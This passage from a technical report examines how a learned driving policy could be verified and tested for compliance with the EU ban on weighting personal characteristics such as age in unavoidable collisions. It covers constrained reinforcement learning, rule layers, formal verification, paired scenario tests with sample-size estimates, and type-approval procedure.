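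The dissertation checks its planner against the EU's weighting ban and concludes that it complies because it uses no personal characteristics. This is correct for the planner itself, since its prediction network receives only a map and past movements and so cannot react to grey hair or a walking stick. But the dissertation leaves the problem of unequal detection to the perception software, which may use a decision rule that nobody chose on ethical grounds. Chan and colleagues point out that the usual rule, picking the most probable label, treats every mistake as equally serious.

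The planner never drove a real car. The prototype took about 2.7 milliseconds to assess each path on a laptop, so it could assess only 37 paths in the tenth of a second available, though faster code would raise that number. The planner also needs a complete list of road users, which a purely end-to-end network doesn't produce.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view, even though a driver who has the car in a blind spot is less certain of what it will do. Their planner gave equal weight to the car's estimate and to the estimates it attributed to others. In 683 simulated scenarios, it lowered the others' risk by 8 to 22 percent and raised the car's own by 7 to 9 percent, compared with a planner that used only the car's view. The team set the others'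 uncertainty by hand. A car that estimated it for each person might infer that a blind pedestrian cannot tell where the car is going. That would be a good reason to slow down, but the car would not be allowed to use it to choose whom to hit.

### Building the rule into training

Other researchers have moved the risk formula from the planner into training. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), a reinforcement learning agent earns 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 15 if it hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Suppose it must choose between not arriving, for 0 points, and a manoeuvre that hits a pedestrian with probability *p* and otherwise reaches the destination. Counting only these points, the manoeuvre's expected score is 25(1 − *p*) − 15*p*, which is positive for any *p* below 62.5 percent. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but the agent would still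 weigh collisions against arrivals.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \eta$$

The policy *π* collects as much reward *r* as it can while its expected total cost *c* stays within a limit *η*. The factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later events count for less. Writing *J* for the expected reward and *D* for the expected cost, the training algorithm solves

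$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(D(\pi) - \eta\big)$$

The multiplier *λ* sets the penalty for exceeding the limit that developers choose. Training raises *λ* while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit.

Li and Okhrin based the cost on Geisslinger's harm model and the Bayes, equality and maximin principles. They trained the agent on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. Average risk to other road users was 0.398 with no ethical cost, 0.158 when they subtracted the cost from the reward, and 0.071 with the constraint at its strictest limit. The last figure has a standard deviation of 0.074, so results varied greatly between scenes. In one scene with a cyclist ahead on a narrow road and heavy oncoming traffic, the agent without an ethical cost overtook too closely, while the constrained agent stayed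 behind.

That experiment constrained risk. To constrain unequal treatment, developers would need a different cost, such as

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\, d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,a),\; \pi(\cdot \mid x,a')\big)\,\big] \le \eta$$

where *d* is 0 if the policy treats both versions of a scene identically and 1 if it never chooses the same manoeuvre for both. Its weakness is that it limits an average. If one training scene in 10,000 is a forced choice, a policy that chose its victim by age every single time would have an average of only 0.0001, well within a limit of 0.001. Developers could calculate the cost over forced choices alone and show the network more of them. Li and Okhrin did something similar for risk, which was close to zero in most scenes, by replaying the informative moments more often. Without this, the agent did not learn to respect its limit. But even a policy with no violations in training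 may behave differently in a new scene.

A reward learned from human judgements gives even less assurance. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a network to take over when braking could no longer prevent a collision. Two raters judged which of two outcomes was more ethical, and a reward model learned from their answers. The team then checked whether the policy followed the rule of choosing the manoeuvre with the fewest casualties. It did so in 42.5 percent of the test scenarios, although a program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set. In about half of the scenarios, the policy sacrificed the car's own occupants when the rule called for something else. Accuracy improved substantially when the team left the raters' judgements out of training.

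The team concludes that such training teaches ethics as people practice it. Two people and 40 test scenarios are weak evidence for that, but the result does show that a reward learned from raters won't enforce a rule the raters don't follow. If the raters preferred to save children, as most visitors to the Moral Machine website did, the policy would probably learn to do the same, and an auditor would find no weight for age in the reward.

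Developers could try instructing a language-based driving model to ignore age. *CARE Drive* (2026) tests how far a vision-language model responds to reasons in its instructions when deciding whether to overtake. The model was more willing to overtake when it had more time before a possible collision, but it responded unevenly to different kinds of reasons. An instruction to ignore age might therefore help in many scenes and have no effect in others. An auditor also cannot rely on what the model says about people. GPT-4o refused to answer when Yoldas and colleagues asked about the gender or ethnicity of pedestrians in photographs, but a trait that a model refuses to name may still influence how it drives.

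### A rule layer that can overrule the network

Waymo and NVIDIA already run a second system beside the learned one. Such a system receives the path the network proposes and either accepts it or substitutes another. If its rule applies to single paths, such as "stop short of the pedestrian", and its information about the scene is correct, the car will comply whatever the network has learned.

Checking the weighting ban requires comparing two runs, so the layer cannot do it on a single path. It can enforce the ban only by taking the decision away from the network. In a forced choice, it could always brake in the car's own lane, or choose by rules that use only positions, speeds and types of road user. The network's estimates of age could then not influence that choice. False alarms would do little harm if the response is to brake, so the layer could intervene whenever it cannot confirm that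 everyone can be spared.

This protection covers only the last second or so. If the network drifts towards old people in ordinary traffic, the layer may take over when an old person is already directly ahead, and the car will then hit that person if it brakes in its lane. The layer also has to choose the substitute path itself, because if it picks from five paths that the network suggests, and all five lead towards the older person, the network has still made the decision.

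A weaker kind of layer only makes the planner try again. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that does this when a path does not fit the reasons of drivers, vulnerable road users or policymakers. In simulation, it helped with everyday conflicts, such as those between safety and efficiency. It would not be enough to enforce the ban, because the planner could make the same choice again.

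The rules in the layer also need checking. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Intel's proposal for how automated cars should avoid collisions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of it into their logic of obligations and found that a car could follow those rules and still facilitate an accident.

### Checking a path while driving

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes an especially strict rule layer that proves each path is safe before the car follows it. For each future moment, the software calculates every road user's reachable set, which is everywhere that road user could be without breaking the laws of physics or the traffic rules. The car's path must stay clear of all these sets.

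Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1.5 metres from the strip of road that the car will drive over, and can move at up to 2 m/s. The pedestrian needs at least 0.75 seconds to reach the strip. At 50 km/h the car travels 10.4 metres in that time, but needs 16.2 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is between 10.4 and 16.2 metres ahead, the car can neither get past in time nor stop, so the check fails. To avoid such a gap, the car needs a speed *v* at which it can stop within the distance it covers in 0.75 seconds. Ignoring the car's length, that means

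$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 8} \le 0.75\,v$$

so *v* can be at most 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

The software also checks a fallback for every path, usually a way to stop, and the car starts a new path only if the fallback passes. If a later check fails, the car carries out the last fallback that passed. It can therefore always reach safety, as long as other road users behave in ways the calculation allows for. But if the calculation rules out pedestrians leaving the pavement when they don't have right of way, the software will approve driving past a child at 50 km/h.

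A car can pass the safety check and still treat people unequally. If the check allows any speed up to 26 km/h, the car could drive past young pedestrians at 15 km/h and old ones at 25. The check also does not help in a forced choice, which normally arises only after somebody has done something that the calculation ruled out, or after the sensors have missed somebody. Every path then endangers a person, so none passes the check, and the proof of safety does not determine whom the car may hit. The method reduces how often the ban applies, but it can't show that the car obeys it.

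### Bounding what a network can do

To prove non-interference for a network, engineers have to cover every possible scene, including those that no test has tried. They do this by calculating with ranges of inputs instead of single values. A tiny network shows how. It has two inputs: *x*, the room available for swerving, from 0 (none) to 1 (plenty), and *a*, which is 1 if the person ahead is old and 0 if not. It calculates

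$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x - 1 + 0.2a), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 1 - 2x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

and the car swerves if *y* is above 0 and brakes otherwise. The operation max(0, …), called ReLU, is common in real networks too.

Take all values of *x* from 0.6 to 1. If *a* = 0, then 2*x* − 1 lies between 0.2 and 1, and so does *h₁*. The value of 1 − 2*x* is negative throughout, so *h₂* is 0, and *y* lies between 0.2 and 1. If *a* = 1, *y* lies between 0.4 and 1.2. The car swerves in both cases, and these few lines have proved it for infinitely many scenes. The same calculation for the other ranges gives:

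| Range of *x* | *y* if *a* = 0 | *y* if *a* = 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | −1 to −0.2 | −1 to −0.2 | Proved: brakes for both |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Undecided |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Proved: swerves for both |

In the middle range, *y* can be above or below 0, so the calculation does not settle the question. A verifier can split the range into smaller pieces or look for a counterexample. At *x* = 0.48, *y* is −0.04 for a young person and 0.12 for an old one, so the car brakes for one and swerves for the other. This counterexample proves that the network violates non-interference.

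If the engineers remove the term 0.2*a*, the network no longer uses age, but a verifier that calculates the two ranges separately still can't prove this, because close to *x* = 0.5 both ranges include 0, however finely it splits them. To prove it, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network on the same *x* and calculate the range of the difference, which is exactly 0.

### From tables to camera images

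Fairness verifiers apply these ideas to networks that make decisions about people from tabular data, such as loan applications. *FairQuant* (2024) defines fairness in a way that amounts to non-interference, with a local version for one person's data and a global version for every possible input. A driving authority would want something close to the global version, but only for forced choices.

*Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) translates the global question into logical and arithmetical conditions and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the conditions at once. Any such values are a counterexample. To make this manageable, Fairify divides the possible inputs into regions and simplifies the network separately for each. In an evaluation on 25 networks from real applications, the tool was able to reach verdicts.

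Verification often finds violations. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports a verification run that found violations in 19 networks, left six undecided and proved none fair. Because verification does not repair a network, the paper proposes guaranteeing fairness through training. *CertiFair* (2022) combines training and verification by rewarding fairness in training and then searching for remaining violations. It also tests a stricter property, under which people with close numerical attributes must get the same result. A car could hardly satisfy this property, because at some point a difference of a few centimetres must decide whether it brakes or swerves.

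*FairProof* (2024) could be useful to an approval authority because it lets a company issue a certificate of fairness for one person's case, which the recipient can check without seeing the network's parameters. The certificate covers only the local version of fairness, so it could confirm that age made no difference in one recorded crash but not that age will never make a difference.

The networks in this research typically have between a few dozen and a few hundred hidden units, like *h₁* and *h₂* above. Their inputs are also small. A common test dataset, from the 1994 US census, has 14 columns per person, while a single colour image from a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel camera contains 6.2 million numbers. Each ReLU unit can be active or inactive, so 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and as FairProof notes, the running time of the simple exact method grows exponentially with the number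 of units. Verifiers use ranges to avoid checking every combination, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and in a large network they may end up too wide to prove anything.

The other obstacle is that a camera image has no entry for age that a verifier could change from 25 to 75, and more computing power would not remove it. A proof that small pixel changes never alter the manoeuvre would be valuable, but it would not cover differences that can come with age, such as a different posture or a walking stick.

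Policies that read an object list are much closer to what verifiers can handle. At each moment, Li and Okhrin's agent receives 61 numbers: 13 about itself and its route, and four for each of up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. None of them is a personal characteristic, so there is nothing to verify yet. If a developer added a field for "older adult" so that the car could drive more gently, a verifier could try to prove that the field never affects a forced choice. The agent's memory would make this harder, because the proof would have to cover sequences of scenes, including those in which the agent received the field's value earlier. The detection of road users would still need a separate test.

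## Scenario tests for equal treatment

Nobody can yet prove non-interference for a network that drives from camera images, so the evidence has to come from tests. Manufacturers and authorities already test automated driving systems on large sets of traffic situations. With small changes, these tests could show whether a car treats a 75-year-old and a 25-year-old alike, but the EU's approval rules do not require this comparison.

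### From a sentence to a test run

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe each traffic situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario describes the same situation as parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, so a computer or a crew on a test track can run it.

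| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 20 to 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance at which the pedestrian comes into view | 10 to 50 m | 20 m |
| Walking speed | 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| Light | Day, dusk or night | Day |
| Parked cars at the kerb | Yes or no | Yes |

With ten values for each of the first three parameters, this table allows 6,000 concrete scenarios, and every further parameter with ten values multiplies that number by ten. Engineers therefore test only a sample. They can estimate how often the car fails if they sample values at the frequencies found on real roads. Using an algorithm to search for values that cause failures finds more of them, but engineers then can't tell how common these failures are.

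Most runs take place in simulation, where thousands cost little and nobody gets hurt. Track tests add the real car, its sensors and a dummy, and public-road tests add ordinary traffic. The European Commission accepts all three kinds of evidence but does not allow approval based on simulation alone.

The scenarios also have to cover the ODD, including every situation the car can reasonably be expected to meet there. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests building scenarios from layers, such as the driving environment, the planned manoeuvre and the event that could lead to a collision. Each layer has a list of descriptors, and combining them can produce situations that nobody had thought of. But the manufacturer writes these lists, and if they contain "pedestrian" but nothing about body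 size or mobility aids, coverage can look complete without a single child or wheelchair user. The guidance is voluntary and offers no advice on the part of the regulation that contains the weighting ban.

The international standard ISO 34502 provides a similar framework, which groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception, in the surrounding traffic or in controlling the vehicle. It was written for motorways, so it is less useful for scenarios involving pedestrians.

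### The people in the prescribed tests

The European Commission's minimum list of track tests includes a "pedestrian target" that stands in the lane, crosses it at 5 km/h, walks along it or swerves within it. The target is usually a soft dummy, which must resemble a person in the ways that matter to the sensors. The Commission does not specify its height, age or build. It asks for special attention to "children and prams" in parking facilities, but the parking test it prescribes also uses only a pedestrian target. No test on the list repeats a run with a different kind of person.

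An authority could add such a test without a change in the law. It chooses the combinations of test parameters, including the type of target, and it may test compliance with any of the performance requirements, including the weighting ban.

The Commission names the scenarios of Euro NCAP, a consumer safety programme, as possible guidance for testing with crossing pedestrians. Euro NCAP has long used both an adult and a child dummy. But in its best-known child scenario, the dummy runs out from behind parked cars. Comparing those results with results for an adult who crosses in full view would not isolate the effect of age, because visibility also differs.

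The prescribed walking speed also favours people who walk at an ordinary adult pace. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid any pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. A child who runs into the road moves faster than that, and if the car cannot avoid the child, the manufacturer may be able to justify merely reducing the impact. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to cut its impact speed by 20 km/h. The pedestrian in the crossing test also moves at exactly 5 km/h, although many old people walk more slowly.

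The newer rules for automated valet parking take body size into account. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The manufacturer declares what this object is. In the tests, the car must not set off while the object is nearby, and must stop for it in up to eight places, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. Other tests use objects that are reflective or hard to distinguish from the background.

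This sets a minimum standard instead of requiring equality, so a manufacturer cannot meet it by making the car worse at detecting adults. But the manufacturer chooses the object, so if it declares a child of 1.10 metres, the standard tests don't cover a toddler of 80 centimetres. The car must still avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the authority can ask for additional scenarios, so the authority should use them to test with someone smaller than the declared minimum.

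### One crossing, two pedestrians

A paired test runs each concrete scenario twice and changes only one personal characteristic between runs. In the crossing from the table above, the pedestrian is 25 years old in one run and 75 in the other, while position, walking speed, clothing, light and weather stay the same. The walking speeds tested should be common at both ages, for example 1.0 to 1.3 m/s.

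In simulation, engineers should script the pedestrian's steps so that they don't change if the car reacts slightly differently. They should also use the same random numbers in both runs. The European Commission already requires manufacturers to be able to repeat simulations exactly, even those with random elements, so their tools should allow this.

Before the first run, engineers need to decide how to handle posture. They could run one series that changes only face, hair and skin, and a second that also adds a stoop. If a difference appears only in the second series, the stoop probably caused it, perhaps because the network misjudged the distance.

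The test should record when the car starts to brake and how fast it is going at any impact. Counting collisions alone would miss most of the differences, since the car will stop for both pedestrians in most pairs. Suppose the pedestrian comes into view 17 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s². The car stops in time if it starts to brake after 0.3 seconds, but hits the pedestrian at 11 km/h if it starts after 0.4 seconds.

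The authority must also set the tolerance in advance, for example an average delay of at most 0.05 seconds and a difference in failure rates of at most one percentage point. A manufacturer that could choose the tolerance after seeing the results would always pass. The limit should apply in one direction only, since a car that brakes earlier for an old person may be taking the extra care that German traffic law requires.

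With a single pedestrian, this test measures unequal protection, and the weighting ban does not apply. To test the ban, engineers need a forced choice with two people, one on each side of the car's path, and a second run in which they swap places:

| Older person on the left | Older person on the right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car steers left | Car steers left | No sign that age matters |
| Car steers right | Car steers right | No sign that age matters |
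| Car steers left | Car steers right | Car steers towards the older person |
| Car steers right | Car steers left | Car steers towards the younger person |

The last two results are breaches if only age differs and chance played no part. Without the swap, a car that always steers left would look biased against whoever was standing on the left. Here the tolerance should allow only for measurement error, because the law permits no weighting, however slight.

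### How many runs it takes

Suppose a car fails to stop in time for 2 percent of younger pedestrians and 3 percent of older ones. If engineers test the two groups in separate, unrelated scenes, the number of runs they need for each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the failure rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. The result is about 3,800 runs per group, or 7,600 in total. To tell 2 percent from 2.5 percent would take about 13,800 per group.

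Pairing saves runs because a dark street or a parked van makes a scene difficult whoever is crossing. Only pairs with different outcomes show an effect of age. If the car fails only for the younger person in a share *b* of the pairs and only for the older person in a share *c*, the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(c-b)^2}$$

All three rows below have failure rates of 2 and 3 percent:

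| Overlap between failures | Fails only for younger (*b*) | Fails only for older (*c*) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 1.94% | 2.94% | 3,800 |
| Most failures in the same scenes | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1,100 |
| Every failure for the younger is also one for the older | 0% | 1% | 800 |

For braking times, pairing can reduce the number of runs much more. In a hypothetical example, the start of braking varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, but the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of only 0.1 seconds. Detecting an average delay of 0.05 seconds would then take about 1,000 runs per group without pairing and just over 30 pairs with it. Engineers could measure the real deviations in a small pilot test.

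A test track cannot supply thousands of runs. With a hundred runs per dummy, testers can reliably distinguish a failure rate of 10 percent from one of 25 percent, but not 2 percent from 3 percent. Track tests are useful for finding large differences and for checking the simulator.

Small tests also create a loophole, because a manufacturer that runs 50 pairs will probably find no significant difference and could present that as evidence of equal treatment. The authority should instead require evidence that the difference lies within the tolerance. If both groups have a failure rate of 2 percent and the tolerance is one percentage point in either direction, this takes about 3,400 unpaired runs per group.

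Testing many characteristics makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, a car that treats everyone alike has a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. A stricter threshold of 0.5 percent for each comparison prevents most of these false alarms but requires about 70 percent more runs.

In an exactly repeatable simulation of a forced choice, one pair with different results shows a breach, but it takes many pairs to show that breaches are rare. If 1,100 randomly chosen pairs all give matching results, engineers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of the scenes they sampled from would give different results.

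### What existing tests have found

The closest thing to a paired test on a track is *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, in which Kidd and Spivey (2025), for the American insurers' institute IIHS, varied a pedestrian dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Three cars with automatic emergency braking approached the dummy at 25 mph as it crossed the road. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, and that neither slowed at all when the clothing had reflective strips. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided a collision in all but one run. These were driver-assistance systems, and clothing is not a personal characteristic, but an authority could use the same procedure with dummies of different sizes or a dummy with a walking frame.

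Software researchers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing. It is useful when people can't say exactly what a program should do but know how its output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes. Typical rules in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) are that a car should slow down if the tester adds a pedestrian ahead of it or changes day to night.

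In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to unavoidable collisions, with non-interference as their rule for equal treatment. They tested the driving system built into VTD, a commercial simulator. The car started at 100 km/h with a woman ahead of it on a zebra crossing and a girl in the lane to the left. It was more likely to hit the girl than the woman.

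This looks like a breach of the ban, but the evidence is weak. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or describe any in which the woman and the girl swapped places, so the car may have swerved left to avoid whoever was in front. In another scene the car hit a pedestrian instead of a boar, which suggests that the system wasn't ranking victims at all. Two of the team's other rules would also be unsuitable for an approval test. One requires the car to minimise casualties, on which the German commission could not agree, and the other requires it to be more likely to hit people who are breaking traffic rules.

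Yoldas and colleagues had far more data for their test of language models, since each characteristic appeared in the same 3,157 written scenes. Mistral, one of the models, chose to stop for 98 percent of women and 97 percent of men, and GPT-4o's answers differed by about half a percentage point between some religions. Both differences were statistically significant, but even tiny differences can be significant with this many scenes, so an authority needs a tolerance as well as a significance test. *AutoTrust* (2024) tested vision-language models on questions about street scenes. Two general-purpose models answered about 5 to 10 percent more accurately when the pedestrian was young, but the accuracy of answers about a picture doesn't show how a car would drive.

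*AETHER* (2026) is the most suitable test bed for learned driving policies. It reconstructs recorded streets in simulation and sends a pedestrian or cyclist across the car's path when the car is between 0.5 and 6 seconds away. Three of the four planners collided only at the two shortest intervals. The fourth, VAD, still hit half of the people who entered two seconds ahead of it. Every pedestrian walked at 1.4 m/s, and the tests did not compare personal characteristics. Engineers could add a second pedestrian model to each run, but they would need many more scenes, because VAD drove only 72 episodes with each method of simulating people.

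### How real the simulated people are

Simulated pedestrians have to move like people, because failure rates in simulation depend partly on how the pedestrians are programmed. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the default pedestrian was hit in 23.3 percent of 2,000 runs, according to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026). A model designed to behave more like a human was hit in 7.5 percent of 10,000 runs, which is still more often than in real traffic. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) found that two driving systems did not hit a human-like pedestrian at any of the tested intervals, whereas results with CARLA's default pedestrian followed no clear pattern.

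This is less of a problem for a paired test, since both runs use the same movements. Scripting them may also reduce realism only slightly. In AETHER's crossing tests, cars hit 16 percent of scripted pedestrians and 20 percent of those controlled by a behaviour model.

Appearance matters more because the paired test changes it. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* studied a pedestrian detector using CARLA and real photographs, and found that skin tone and body size both affected its performance, depending on the mix of people in the scene. A simulator can reproduce such effects only if its people look enough like real ones. If it ages a young man only by colouring his hair grey, a car can pass the test and still treat real old people differently because of how they stand.

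The European Commission requires manufacturers to compare their simulations with physical tests, using measures such as detection rates and the start of braking. To test for equal treatment, manufacturers should make this comparison separately for each group. Suppose the simulated car detects adults and children at 40 metres, while the real car detects adults at 39 metres and children at 30. A company that checks its simulator only with an adult dummy will find an error of one metre. It will miss the ten-metre error for children, and its simulation will wrongly show that the car detects both groups at the same distance.

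### Reaching the forced choice

Random sampling seldom produces a forced choice. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, the choice existed only if the pedestrian appeared between 11.6 and 16.2 metres ahead. If engineers draw distances evenly between 5 and 50 metres, about one run in ten falls in that range, and a forced choice also requires someone in the path the car would swerve into. Such scenes are far rarer in recordings of real traffic.

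A search can find them faster. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first looks for conflicts, which are scenes that might lead to a collision, and then alters those scenes until a collision occurs. In tests on the driving software Baidu Apollo, a single search produced up to 12 distinct types of collision, twice as many as the best earlier methods. A better driver could avoid many of the collisions found this way, so engineers would still have to check whether any possible manoeuvre spares everyone. They could then add the swap and search for scenes in which it changes the car's decision.

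It would be better to let the car drive normally and have two people step out from behind parked vans than to start it at 100 km/h in front of a zebra crossing, as Tang and colleagues did. Their method is quicker but less convincing, because a learned policy may never have encountered that situation in training, and its memory contains nothing about how it got there. Authorities already have some experience testing unavoidable collisions, since the European Commission's prescribed tests include vehicles that cut in too late for the car to avoid them.

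### Training to the test

If developers know the scenarios in advance, they can include them in the training data. A network may then learn to treat the standard dummies equally but not real people. For example, it could learn to ignore the grey wig on a test dummy but still treat a person with a walking stick differently. This can happen unintentionally, because developers normally retrain a network on the cases it got wrong.

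Progress in driver assistance can be uneven. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, cars in tests by the motoring club AAA avoided none of the night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025. The club also tested high-visibility clothing, which helped some of the systems but made others fail to detect the pedestrian at all.

Testers usually keep part of a test secret so that manufacturers cannot train on it. An authority could publish the logical scenarios, the list of characteristics and the tolerance, but draw new concrete values and pedestrians for each approval. It should not give the manufacturer the failed pairs as training examples unless it has new pairs for the retest.

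### The central catalogue

In rule 18, the German commission proposed that manufacturers hand relevant scenarios to a central catalogue run by a neutral body, to help develop general standards and acceptance tests. The catalogue would be especially useful for testing equal treatment, because one company may record very few near-misses involving wheelchair users, while all of them together would have many more. The neutral body could also test every manufacturer on the same pairs, so that no company could leave out the people its cars handle badly.

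No such catalogue exists for EU type approval. The European Commission's minimum list is common to all manufacturers, but beyond it each company generates its own scenarios and documents how. Ciuffo and colleagues state that they offer no method for turning generated scenarios into a concrete catalogue. Some databases, such as Safety Pool at the University of Warwick, collect scenarios from several organisations, but EU rules don't require manufacturers to contribute to them or to be tested on them.

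International work is at an early stage. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, France submitted a proposal to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles in January 2026 for a group on sharing information for scenario-based assessments. The proposal followed a workshop in November 2025. Sharing information would be a start, but authorities also need common scenarios they can run.

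A catalogue built only from recorded incidents would omit some cases in which a car failed to detect someone. If a car passed a child without detecting or hitting her, its log may not show her, and the company would have no incident to report. The neutral body would therefore have to add its own paired scenarios with people whom the contributing cars may have missed.

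## What an approval authority can certify

An approval authority approves a vehicle type based on a file, an audit and a limited number of tests. It does not certify that a car obeys one particular rule, and the weighting ban is one of dozens of requirements. An official could ask about the ban at several steps of the EU procedure, but no step requires the official to ask for any particular evidence.

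### The application

Suppose the company that builds the 50 km/h shuttle fits it with a learned policy and applies for EU type approval. It first fills in the information document, a European Commission form that covers the ODD, the sensors, the specifications for normal and emergency operation, the acceptance criteria, and the test results with their uncertainty. The form has no entry for the weighting ban, but the company could address the ban under emergency operation or under "demonstration of compliance".

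The company also declares that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks. That declaration concerns overall risk and, unlike the one required for a German permit, does not cover the ban.

The shuttle company still has its duty even though the entry is missing. The authority must assess whether the documentation shows that the ADS meets all the performance requirements, including the ban, but the European Commission hasn't specified what evidence would be enough.

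Its most relevant requirement is the list of input variables and their effects, which was already in the 2021 draft. For the shuttle, the accurate entry is "camera images". From that entry alone, an authority would learn only that no input is labeled "age".

The manufacturer must also analyse the decision-making behind emergency manoeuvres, and a study of forced choices would belong in that analysis. The European Commission treats the analysis as confidential. It stays with the manufacturer, who opens it for inspection and keeps it for ten years after production ends. An official can read the paired tests at the company's offices, but the regulation gives outside researchers no right to see the tests, so they could not check whether the pairs included anyone in a wheelchair.

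### Audits, spot checks and a missing yardstick

Before the company can get approval for the shuttle, it needs a certificate for its safety management system, the set of processes it uses to design, test, release and monitor its vehicles. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier if the company does not correct serious failings at once.

The European Commission requires assessors to know two technical standards, one on faults in electronic systems and one on hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough, and to understand how cybersecurity affects both. It does not require them to know about discrimination. An auditor could still ask whether the company has a written procedure for reporting and correcting the problem when its own engineers discover that the driving policy favours younger people.

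The authority then examines the safety concept, the measures meant to keep the ADS safe. It spot-checks whether the argument for them is logical and whether the company has implemented them. The company has to show that the ADS does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

An authority can learn almost nothing about equal treatment from the overall comparison. The European Commission mentions one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of an acceptance criterion. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example and that manufacturers may choose another measure. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles running ten hours a day would drive about 5.5 million hours a year, so it could meet the criterion with roughly one death every two years. Nobody could tell from so few deaths whether age had influenced any of them.

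The comparison by scenario is more useful. An authority could treat "a 75-year-old crosses slowly" as its own scenario, and the company would then have to show that the shuttle is no more dangerous to that pedestrian than a human driver would be. This would set a minimum level of protection for older people but would not establish equal treatment, because the shuttle might be much safer than a human driver for young pedestrians and barely safer for old ones.

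In a second addendum to the guidance on the regulation, Ciuffo and colleagues (2025) write that the authority expects the manufacturer's documentation to contain the evidence of compliance. The authority's own task, in their view, is to judge whether that evidence is correct and complete, partly by sampling it and running tests. An authority that wants paired tests should therefore ask for them before the manufacturer compiles its file, because it can't realistically run thousands of pairs itself.

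The second addendum again gives no guidance on the paragraph that contains the ban. An earlier addendum, also from 2025, covers safety management and remote management. The omission from the second addendum is weak evidence of the European Commission's view of the ban, since that addendum gives no guidance on any of the performance requirements, including those on emergency braking. But the regulation itself sets speeds and distances for braking tests, while an official has no test or threshold for the ban.

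Compliance with a rule is much easier for an authority to check when the rule contains a number, as a 2026 dispute over Tesla's driver assistance shows. A regulator objected that the system exceeded speed limits. Anyone can check this from a single drive by comparing the logged speed with the posted limit. A manufacturer may argue about whether the driver or the software is responsible, but can hardly dispute the number. An official who suspected the same car of favouring younger pedestrians would need a second run with a different pedestrian, an agreed list of personal characteristics, and usually access to the software.

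### The certificate and later software

If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate with entries for the ODD, the maximum speed, the sensors, human supervision, data storage, cybersecurity and the software version, but none for the weighting ban. The assessment report has space for comments and for a review of additional information, where the authority could record which paired tests it examined and the results.

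Once the authority has accepted the evidence, the European Commission deems the remaining risk acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the ADS's lifetime. The certificate shows that officials found the file adequate, but it does not show that they established how the shuttle chooses between two people.

Even a thorough assessment can go out of date within months, because developers keep retraining their networks. Under the EU rules, the approved software carries an identification number, which the manufacturer must change when a new version alters a unit's function in a way that matters for the regulation. Retraining might change which of two people the shuttle hits, even if every function in the file remains as the company described it. On the behaviour reading of the ban, that change clearly matters for the regulation,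 but the company may notice it only if it repeats the paired tests for every release.

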